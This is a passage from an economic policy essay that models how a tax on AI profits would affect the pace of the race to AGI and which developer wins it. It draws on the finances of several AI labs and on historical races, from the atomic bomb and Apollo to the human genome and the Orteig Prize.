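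If a 50% profit tax applies and neither developer can deduct any costs, the commercial developer's prize falls to 55 and the mission-driven developer's to 80. In this model a developer's chance of winning equals its share of the combined prizes, so the mission-driven developer's chance rises to 80/135, or 59%. Total spending equals the product of the two prizes divided by their sum, or 32.6.

| Tax rate | Commercial developer's prize | Mission-driven developer's prize | Mission-driven developer's chance | Total spending |
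|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 21% | 81.1 | 91.6 | 53% | 43.0 |
| 50% | 55 | 80 | 59% | 32.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 60 | 86% | 8.6 |

A 50% profit tax slows the race by about a third and makes the mission-driven developer the likely winner instead of the commercial one. The commercial developer cuts its spending to 13.3, while the mission-driven developer cuts only to 19.3.

If both developers can deduct the same share of their costs, the deductions change the pace of the race but not either one's chance of winning. With full deductions, the effective prizes under a 50% tax are 110 and 160. The mission-driven developer's chance of winning is still 59%, but total spending is 65.2, which is more than without the tax.

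The tax can instead favour the commercial developer if that developer deducts more of its costs. Suppose the commercial developer belongs to a profitable company and deducts everything, while the mission-driven developer loses money and effectively deducts 40%. The commercial developer's prize is then 110 and the mission-driven developer's is 100, so the mission-driven developer's chance of winning falls to 48%. The mission-driven developer gains from the tax only if it can deduct more than about 55% of its costs. OpenAI and Anthropic can probably deduct between 30% and 60%, so either might lose ground to a rich competitor even if it cared less about money than the competitor did.

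### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence planned to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it has no sales and no profit to tax yet. That may change, since Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that a product might be close.

A company without customers depends entirely on investors. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia, according to Economist figures cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. Nvidia called its investment "substantial" but did not name a sum. The two companies say the deal will give Safe Superintelligence ten times as much computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

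Nvidia may get much of its money back by selling chips, but the venture capital firms that put in about $2 billion will earn a return only if the company builds something enormously valuable. A windfall tax would fall on that kind of profit. Suppose the firms see a 2% chance that the company will be worth $2 trillion in today's money. Its expected value would then be $40 billion, and they would happily invest at the latest valuation of roughly $30 billion. If they believed that a future tax would halve the $2 trillion, the expected value would fall to $20 billion and they would want a much lower price.

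Safe Superintelligence is therefore among the developers least exposed to a tax on this year's profits, but among the most exposed to a credible tax on the profits of superintelligence. Many smaller companies are in a similar position. The Economist counted 29 AI laboratories founded over two years, which raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial.

### xAI inside SpaceX

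xAI has a founder with firm control and a sister business that makes money. Musk holds 85.1% of SpaceX's votes, and in 2025 its satellite internet service, Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.42 billion. But the AI division lost $6.36 billion that year, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, and SpaceX also spent about $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings for AI, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX historic IPO filing reveals $5.5 billion loss, Elon Musk’s tight grip*. Starlink could not pay for all of that.

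So Musk turned to outside investors, seeking $75 billion from a share sale to fund AI and rocket launches (The Business Times, *SpaceX seeks US$75 billion in record IPO to fund AI, launch*, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, 76% of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in capital spending went to AI (The Korea Herald, *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*). At that rate of AI spending, the whole $75 billion would last about two and a half years.

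The AI division also depends on money from a competitor, Anthropic, which has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, though either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice what the division lost in 2025. A tax that made Anthropic cut its computing budget could leave xAI short of money too.

Deductions are more useful to SpaceX than to a company that sells only AI, because SpaceX can set them against Starlink's profits. Those profits could have offset at most about 70% of the AI division's 2025 loss, and probably less, because the rocket business also loses money.

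Musk's pay gives mixed evidence about his motives. SpaceX's board has tied much of it to establishing a permanent colony on Mars and building enormous data centres in space. A profit tax would not make either goal less attractive to someone who wants it for its own sake. But if the reward is SpaceX shares, as such rewards usually are, the tax would make those shares worth less.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek used to be the clearest example of a developer that did not need investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was paying for everything through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, adding that the problem was the ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

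DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in the first half of 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), about 20 billion yuan of it from the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Most of the other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*. A state-backed fund was the exception and kept its voting rights.

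According to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, DeepSeek was completing a second funding round of about 100 billion yuan in October, with the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent among the largest investors, and had hired a bank to prepare for a stock market listing. Unless Liang also contributed to the second round, his own money makes up only about 13% of the total.

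In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang tells investors that companies building large models cannot possibly take most of the profit from AI, because too many of them compete and none is far ahead. He expects a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. The transcript is a translation of an unofficial recording, which Liang has not confirmed. If he believes what he says in it, money is a small part of what he hopes to gain, and even a heavy profit tax would hardly discourage him. But those investors had valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion, and they presumably expect much more.

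He also told them that DeepSeek has to make money to survive, because "the government won't give me a single cent". Some investors have pressed the company to find more ways to charge users, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. A US profit tax would still affect DeepSeek less than its American competitors, because it would not reach DeepSeek's earnings in China.

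### Meta

Meta can pay for more of its research from its own profits than the other three can, and Zuckerberg's votes let him decide how much to spend. On the *Access* podcast in September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to build superintelligence was the bigger risk.

He was boasting in public to an audience that included potential recruits, but his record supports the claim. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, has lost more than $70 billion since late 2020, and he has kept funding it. Few chief executives whom shareholders could dismiss would have kept their jobs through such losses.

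Shareholders still have some influence. Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, and Zuckerberg then cut about 21,000 jobs, although no investor could have forced him to. Meta also sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and arranged about $27 billion of private financing for a data centre in Louisiana. A profit tax matters little to these lenders, since Meta pays their interest before it calculates its taxable profit.

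A tax on digital advertising revenue, like the one in Senator Kelly's bill, would cost Meta far more than a tax on AI profits. A 5% tax, for example, would take about $10 billion a year, roughly a seventh of what Meta spent on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. That could slow its AI work unless Zuckerberg chose to cut something else.

### Rich incumbents and billionaires

A developer that cares little about profit may depend more than any other developer on investors who do care about it. A profit tax could therefore leave the race to companies with large existing businesses and founders with large fortunes.

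The earlier example assumed that both developers could spend as much as they wanted. Suppose instead that the mission-driven developer can spend only what its investors will provide. The investors get nothing from the mission, so they provide no more than their expected share of the money prize. The commercial developer can still spend as much as it wants.

| | Mission-driven developer's chance | Total spending |
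|---|---|---|
| No tax | 40% | 40 |
| 50% tax, no deductions | 36% | 20 |
| 50% tax, commercial developer deducts everything and mission-driven developer 40% | 23% | 25 |

Without a tax, the mission-driven developer is already at a disadvantage, because it wants to spend about 25 but its investors will fund only 16. A profit tax makes this worse, and much worse if the commercial developer can use its deductions immediately. The tax still slows the race, but it also makes the mission-driven developer less likely to win.

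Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, faced a similar problem. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes a biography in which Larry Page told him he could spend the prime of his career gathering resources on Google's scale, or join Google and do the work immediately. Hassabis joined. He later complained that Google saw him as just another employee, and ChinaTalk reports that he resigned in August 2026. A tax that made independent funding more expensive would push more founders to give up their independence for a large company's resources.

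Raising money can also change how a mission-driven company presents itself. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic claims a grand mission in its prospectus but tries to sound like a normal company, and plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That could be ordinary legal caution, but a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments has good reason to reassure the investors it will ask for more money.

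Founders who can spend their own fortunes do not have to reassure investors. In an Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times, Kreps said the trial of Musk's lawsuit was a reminder of how much the future of AI depends on a few powerful people and their rivalries. A profit tax that discouraged ordinary investors could make that group smaller. Self-funding has limits, because developing frontier AI now costs more than most billionaires can afford. Liang's $3 billion would pay for only about five weeks of SpaceX's capital spending on AI. Musk could pay for much more, but he would have to sell some of his shares, which make up most of his wealth.

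### Charities and other countries

A developer might try to escape the tax by changing its owner or its country. Having a tax-exempt owner, such as the OpenAI Foundation, does not exempt a company from the tax, so the developer would have to become a charity itself, as OpenAI once was. Even then, the US Treasury might tax any sales that had little to do with its charitable purpose.

If the mission-driven developer in the original example became a tax-exempt charity and kept its full prize of 100, its chance of winning under a 50% tax would be 65% instead of 59%. But a charity cannot sell shares or pay its backers a return, so the exemption would mostly help someone who already had the money.

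Developers that want money have the most reason to move abroad, because they lose the most to the tax. If the commercial developer moved out of the tax's reach and the mission-driven one stayed, the mission-driven developer's chance of winning would fall to 44%, and total spending would be 44.4 instead of 32.6.

Moving an existing American company abroad is difficult. Under a 2004 law, the United States generally keeps taxing a company that adopts a foreign parent if its old shareholders still own at least 80% of the combined business. To avoid this, Anthropic, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, would need to merge with a foreign company worth more than $375 billion. Starting the next developer abroad, or moving a small one, would be much simpler. Safe Superintelligence had about 20 employees in 2025 and already had an office in Tel Aviv, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence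 startup raises $2b*.

Researchers can move more easily than companies. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016), Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva used patent records since 1977 to study how top income tax rates affect where the best inventors live. They estimate that if a country raised its top rate from 40% to 50%, leaving inventors a sixth less of each extra dollar, the number of top foreign inventors living there would fall by about 17% and the number of top native inventors by about 0.5%.

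The study is about income tax, but a profit tax also reduces researchers' earnings by lowering the value of their shares. The engineer in the earlier example would lose 40% of her pay if a tax halved the value of her shares. Applying the study's estimates mechanically to that loss would imply that about 40% of the foreign stars would leave. That figure is almost certainly too high, because American developers would still pay more than most foreign employers.

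Akcigit and his colleagues also found that inventors are less sensitive to a country's taxes if their employer does more of its research there. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which do most of their research in the United States, may therefore be less likely to leave the country than staff at Google DeepMind, who could transfer to its large London office.

Companies also respond to taxes. Akcigit, Grigsby, Nicholas and Stantcheva (2022), in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, found that when an American state raised its corporate tax rate by one percentage point, the number of patents there fell by roughly 6%. Part of that fall came from inventors moving to other states, which is much easier than leaving the country, so a national tax should drive away less research for each percentage point.

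### Whether a mission-driven winner would be safer

A developer whose leaders would give up profit for their mission can hold back a dangerous model even if it would sell well. Safe Superintelligence has no customers waiting for the next release, and it has promised to keep its safety work ahead of its models' capabilities. A commercial developer that has borrowed heavily or promised investors rapid growth is less free to wait.

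But a developer that cares little about profit may also care little about safety. According to ChinaTalk, nobody raised the dangers of AGI during Liang's four-hour meeting with investors. He told them that DeepSeek wants each model to help build the next one, because this is the fastest route to AGI. Amodei wants legal speed limits on a version of this process. And because DeepSeek publishes its models, it cannot withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

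Commercial motives can restrain a developer as well. Businesses avoid unreliable products, and shareholders can sue or sell if an accident costs them money. Customers also find faults that a developer's own tests miss. Safe Superintelligence has none of these checks, and it is so secretive that job candidates have had to lock their phones in a signal-blocking container before entering its offices, JNS reports. Few people outside the company would know if its founders were wrong about safety.

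A strong mission does not always make people hurry. DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime, and they choose their own projects for about half their time. ChinaTalk writes that Liang does not sound as if he is racing against time, though it suggests this may be partly because a company that is behind has reason to hope the race is far from over.

A change in who leads would probably matter less than a change in pace. Suppose, with invented figures, that a win by the commercial developer carries a 20% chance of disaster, while a win by the mission-driven developer carries a 10% chance if it is careful and 30% if it is reckless. Suppose that a slower race cuts each risk by a tenth and a faster one raises each by a tenth. The table gives the overall chance of disaster when both developers can spend what they want.

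| | Mission-driven developer is careful | Mission-driven developer is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 15% | 25% |
| 50% tax, no deductions (slower race) | 12.7% | 23.3% |
| 50% tax, full deductions (faster race) | 15.5% | 28.5% |

With these figures, the slower race makes the tax do more good than harm even if it favours a reckless developer, unless a win by the mission-driven developer would carry a risk of more than 80%. If both developers can deduct everything, though, the faster race cancels the benefit of a more careful winner.

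## Past technology races run for prestige, priority or fear

No government has taxed the winnings of a race to AGI, so nobody knows how developers would respond. Earlier technology races offer some evidence, because many promised the winner little money, and in some the financial reward or the rival disappeared partway through. The relevant questions for each race are how much money the winner stood to make, what else was at stake, and how the pace changed when the money or the rival disappeared.

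### The atomic bomb

Nobody stood to make a fortune by building the atomic bomb first. The US government paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb, and owned the result. The chemical company DuPont, which built the reactors that made plutonium, took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs.

Fear of a German bomb started the American atomic bomb project. Several of the physicists who first pressed for it were refugees from the Nazis. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence reports to support this, and the warning helped his case for speeding up his own work. At about the same time, German officials decided that a bomb would take too much effort, so the Americans moved to full-scale production just as Germany was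 dropping out.

They learned this only gradually. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that Germany had no serious bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while some reports still suggested otherwise. That November an American team found papers in Strasbourg which, according to its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, proved that Germany had no bomb. His account appears in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Groves's standard of proof had much the same effect as Musk's later advice to overestimate competitors, because people who need certainty that a rival has stopped seldom slow down.

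The pace did not slow. Groves testified in 1954 that the secretary of war had told him to finish as early as possible to end the war, and to save even a single day where he could. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Los Alamos laboratory tested the first bomb on 16 July.

This is weaker evidence of momentum than it seems. The United States was still at war with Japan, so the bomb still had a military purpose. The government had also built most of the expensive plants by the end of 1944, so stopping then would have saved little money.

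The physicist Joseph Rotblat, a Pole on the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave the project because the German threat had gone. He explains his decision in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a memoir he published in 1985. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Towards the end of the year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project. Rotblat asked to go home and sailed on Christmas Eve.

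Rotblat's departure does well on the cost test. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. They admitted that the file was worthless but forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. He then gave up weapons research for medical physics. Other explanations are harder to rule out. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and he may well have been.

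Rotblat also recorded why colleagues who had joined out of fear of Germany stayed on. Most often they told him they were curious whether their calculations would prove right, and would join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others thought a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives, and some feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

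Some of the conversations he reported took place before he announced his departure and others many years later, so some of the reasons may be rationalisations. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, gave a similar picture. He told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only once it has worked. In a written statement for the same hearing, which Polenberg reprints in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), he recalled that every directive he received had stressed extreme urgency. He wrote that by the time Germany was defeated, the staff felt both hope and anxiety about what the bomb might lead to, but he mentioned no wish to stop.

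A profit tax could not have weakened any of these reasons, except perhaps the worry about careers.

The pace did fall once the whole war was over. Scientists left Los Alamos for universities, and by 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own, and within weeks the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb. The advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed it, but President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Research slowed when no rival was in sight and sped up when one appeared, as one would expect of a race driven by fear.

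### The Moon

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. President Kennedy at first delayed deciding whether to send Americans to the Moon, because estimates of more than $20 billion seemed too high, according to *Reevaluating NASA’s Priorities*. About a week later, in his *Memorandum for Vice President* (Kennedy, 1961), he asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it. He also asked whether any other space programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win".

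Kennedy wanted a contest that the Soviets had not already won. He announced the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961 more for this reason than for what scientists wanted to learn. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, written in response to the president's questions, NASA's Hugh Dryden saw no chance of being first with a space laboratory for several people, because earlier flights had shown that the Soviets could do this, but some chance of being first around the Moon. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, told Kennedy that a Moon landing in 1966 or 1967 was the first dramatic project the United States could win.

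In a private, taped meeting on 21 November 1962, Kennedy and James Webb, the head of NASA, discussed spending about $440 million more that year, which might bring the moon landing forward by about six months. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* shows Kennedy insisting that the landing was NASA's top priority and that this was "whether we like it or not, in a sense a race". Arriving second would be "like being second any time". Webb wanted to aim for leadership in space more broadly, and warned that scientists in universities and industry doubted that the landing should come first. Kennedy replied that other research could wait six or nine months. Without the race, he said, the country should not be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space".

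Kennedy said that without a rival he would not favour spending $6 billion or $7 billion just to find out about space, and would spread the work over five or ten years. Outsiders normally have to guess at this. The remark does well on the privacy test, although Kennedy knew he was recording the meeting.

Money mattered to the contractors. Webb told Kennedy that McDonnell, which was building the two-man Gemini spacecraft, wanted to spend $25 million a month on it, but NASA would allow only $16 million. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 people to work on the first stage of the Moon rocket instead of the 3,900 NASA had planned. Both companies had engineers to spare, and NASA was paying their costs. A company in that position has reason to hurry whatever the tax on its profit.

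More money might not have made much difference. Webb doubted that the $440 million would speed up the landing, and Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official, warned that a crash programme that ran into trouble could take longer than a steadier one. Kennedy never asked Congress for the money. NASA's later analysis, *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, concludes that the extra funds would probably have changed little. The last part to be ready was the lunar module, which carried the astronauts down to the surface, and its designers faced technical problems that more money could not have solved faster.

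According to NASA, there was no solid evidence in 1962 of a Soviet programme to land on the Moon, and the Soviets had not in fact committed to one. They did not believe the Americans were serious either. The American programme still went ahead at full speed, much as the Manhattan Project had after Germany dropped out of the race.

But Kennedy did try to end the race. He proposed a joint mission to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ten days after announcing the goal, and again at the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev was not interested. In a 1963 recording released by the JFK Library (2011), Kennedy asked Webb why they should spend so much to put a man on the Moon. He wanted to find a military use for the spending, because otherwise it would "look like a stunt". People whose first reason for racing has weakened may look for another before they think of stopping, and the war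 with Japan had provided one at Los Alamos.

The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion. NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at more than 4% of federal spending and was already falling when Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in July 1969, partly because of the cost of the Vietnam War. During 1970 NASA cancelled three of the remaining landings. The last crew came home in December 1972, and by 1975 the agency's share of federal spending was about 1%. Winning the race had removed the main reason for the spending. Scientists wanted the three cancelled missions, and much of the hardware for them already existed, but Congress had never funded the programme for the sake of knowledge.

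### The human genome

A company raced governments and a charity to read the human genome, the full sequence of a person's DNA. The US government began the Human Genome Project with partners abroad in 1990, and the project was due to finish in 2005 at a cost of about $3 billion. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon called Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million.

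In the race to sequence the human genome, Celera planned to make money by selling drug companies access to its database and patenting some of the genes it found. Its founders also wanted to be first. Scientists in the public Human Genome Project could expect credit but no profit, and they feared that a private company would own knowledge they thought should belong to everybody. Since 1996 they had published new stretches of DNA within a day of sequencing them.

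The public side sped up as soon as it had a rival. Within days of the announcement, the Wellcome Trust, the British charity that paid for much of the work, roughly doubled its funding. The project's leaders brought their deadlines forward twice.

| Date of plan | Target for a working draft | Target for the finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None | 2005 |
| October 1998 | End of 2001 | 2003 |
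| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

Some of this speed would have come anyway, because Perkin-Elmer had developed a much faster sequencing machine and sold it to both sides. But the case suggests that money matters in races of this kind. Investors funded Celera in the hope of profit, and its arrival made scientists who expected no profit work faster. A tax heavy enough to stop investors from backing Celera in 1998 would probably have delayed the draft for everyone.

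In 2000, during the race to sequence the human genome, the expected profit suddenly looked smaller. On 14 March President Clinton and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, said in a joint statement that scientists everywhere should have free access to the raw genome data. Celera's shares fell by about a fifth that day, while the Nasdaq index fell by about 4%. If investors expected the loss to last, a fall of a fifth is roughly what they should expect from raising today's US profit tax from 21% to 37%.

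Celera did not slow down. On 6 April it announced that it had finished sequencing one person's DNA and would start putting the pieces in order. It completed its first assembly in June, well ahead of its promised three-year schedule. On the public side, Jim Kent, a graduate student in California, wrote a program in about a month to assemble the project's data, partly because he feared that Celera would patent the genes. His program finished three days before Celera's. On 26 June both sides announced their drafts together at the White House.

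This is not a clean experiment. The statement was not binding and supported patents on inventions based on genes, and two days later the US patent office said its policy had not changed. Investors may have overreacted, and biotechnology shares had risen so steeply that winter that many were due to fall. Celera was also too close to finishing for a lower share price to matter much. Most importantly, it had sold new shares for about $940 million early in March, when the price was far higher, so it did not need to raise more money before it finished.

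The loss of the prize had more effect later. The public data was free, so fewer customers had reason to pay for Celera's. Venter left in January 2002, and the company turned to developing drugs. In 2005 it stopped selling access to its database and released the data. It never produced a finished genome. The public project, with no profit to lose, spent three more years filling the gaps in its draft. Both sides wanted something besides money, but after they shared credit for the draft, only the side funded by governments and a charity kept working on the genome.

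Celera's sales also held back other scientists. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that the public project sequenced first. Celera protected its data by contract, so anyone who wanted to build a product from it had to negotiate a licence until the public project sequenced and published the same gene. The protection lasted two years at most. Even so, Williams estimated that it reduced later research and product development on Celera's genes by roughly 20% to 30%.

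Her finding suggests that the way a money prize is cut affects later research. Free publication took away Celera's profit and made research easier for everyone else. A profit tax would have taken part of the profit but left the licences in place, so it would not have sped up later research. Someone who wants a slower race might see that as an advantage of the tax.

### The Orteig Prize

In 1919 Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered $25,000 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris. The offer ran for five years and nobody made a serious attempt, because engines were not reliable enough. Orteig renewed it, and in September 1926 the French pilot René Fonck crashed on take-off in an overloaded aeroplane. Six men died trying to win the prize before Charles Lindbergh won it on 21 May 1927.

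Many accounts claim that nine teams spent $400,000 between them, or 16 times the prize. The XPRIZE Foundation, which organises prize contests, has done much to spread this figure, usually given without a breakdown. The total is plausible. Press estimates put the three best-funded attempts at around $100,000 each. Fonck led one, the naval officer Noel Davis led another with help from the American Legion, and the polar explorer Richard Byrd led the third, paid for by the department-store heir Rodman Wanamaker. Lindbergh's attempt cost about $15,000, which leaves $85,000 for the other five teams. But these are round numbers, and Byrd said he was not flying for the prize. Without his attempt, the ratio falls to about 12.

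In the contest model described earlier, nine equal competitors together spend eight-ninths of what winning is worth to each of them. If they spent $400,000, winning was worth about $450,000 to each, and Orteig's cheque made up less than 6% of that. Removing the cheque would have cut their spending by the same proportion.

The other 94% was not all for glory. Aircraft builders hoped for orders, and Lindbergh's backers were businessmen who wanted to promote St Louis as a centre of aviation. Lindbergh earned $50,000 from a promotional tour and much more from a book. An income tax would have reached a good deal of this, because fame is easier to turn into money than a medal is.

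The $25,000 prize alone could have justified backing Lindbergh, but only if his backers thought he had at least a 60% chance of winning it. Counting only the prize money, the teams that spent $100,000 would have lost $75,000 even if they had won.

After Lindbergh landed, nobody else could win the prize money or the credit for being first. But Clarence Chamberlin, whose plane had also been waiting in New York, took off two weeks later with its owner, Charles Levine, and flew past France to Germany. Byrd flew at the end of June and came down in the sea off Normandy. Both men's planes were already paid for, and Chamberlin could still beat Lindbergh's distance record.

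Prize money seems to have mattered more in a contest later that summer. The pineapple grower James Dole offered $25,000 for first place and $10,000 for second in a race from California to Hawaii. Two crews had already made the flight before the race started in August, so none of the racers could be the first to make the crossing. Eight aeroplanes still started and two arrived. Ten people died before, during and after the race. Publicity was part of the attraction, but so many pilots probably would not have set out on the same day without the money.

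### A race that ended when the money did

In the 1960s Britain and France were jointly building a supersonic airliner, and the Soviet Union and the United States were each building their own. All of them wanted the prestige of going first. The American government chose Boeing's design, agreed to pay most of the development cost, and expected to recover the money through royalties on sales.

The Soviet supersonic airliner first flew in December 1968 and the British and French Concorde two months later, while Boeing had yet to finish a prototype. In March 1971 Congress stopped funding Boeing's plane, after arguments about noise, the atmosphere and whether airlines would buy enough of the planes. Boeing and its investors did not carry on at their own expense, though a developer driven by rivalry should have hurried to catch up. National pride was as much at stake as before, but it was worth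 nothing to the company's shareholders.

Britain and France had the same doubts about sales and a much weaker case on costs, but their governments kept paying for Concorde. It entered service in 1976, and only the two countries' own airlines bought it. The governments could keep spending for prestige long after a private company would have stopped.

### How far these cases resemble AI

Governments paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, and a government does not pay tax on its own spending. Both races took place under US profit taxes much heavier than today's 21%. The tax on excess profits reached 95% during the Second World War, and the ordinary corporate rate was 52% in 1962. Neither tax seems to have slowed the work, but this is weak evidence about AI because the government was the customer and covered the contractors' costs.

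Private investors provide most of the money OpenAI and Anthropic spend on the race, so Celera is a better guide to what a tax would do to them. Its case suggests that a smaller prize has little immediate effect on a company that has just raised money, but matters more when the company must decide whether to continue. Anthropic, which recently raised about $105 billion, is in the same position as Celera in March 2000. Boeing's case shows what can happen to a company that is behind its rivals and has no one willing to fund it.

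Alphabet and Meta are more like the governments, because they have other profits to spend and founders whom shareholders cannot outvote. But those founders cannot raise taxes, and they have reason to care about the share price.

AI also costs far more than most of these races did, and few people or charities could pay that much for glory. Wanamaker could pay for an attempt to fly across the Atlantic because he liked the idea. The whole Moon programme cost roughly $300 billion in today's money, and Anthropic alone has made commitments worth about three times that, nearly all for computing.

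Another difference is that the Moon race had a clear end. Once Armstrong had landed, Congress had a good excuse to stop paying for it. A developer that reached AGI first would have a product to sell and probably the money to improve it, and its rivals could dispute for years whether it had reached AGI. Developers could also find it harder than Groves did to learn that a rival had dropped out, because no army will search the rival's laboratories and read its papers.

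These cases are not a fair sample either. People remember races that somebody won, and they tell the stories of determined scientists and pilots more often than those of investors who declined to pay. The Moon landing, for example, is much more famous than the airliner Boeing never built. A list of famous races will therefore make motives other than money look stronger than they are.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program show how much a government will spend when it fears a rival. If a profit tax drove private investors out of AI while Washington still feared China, Congress might decide to fund the race with public money.
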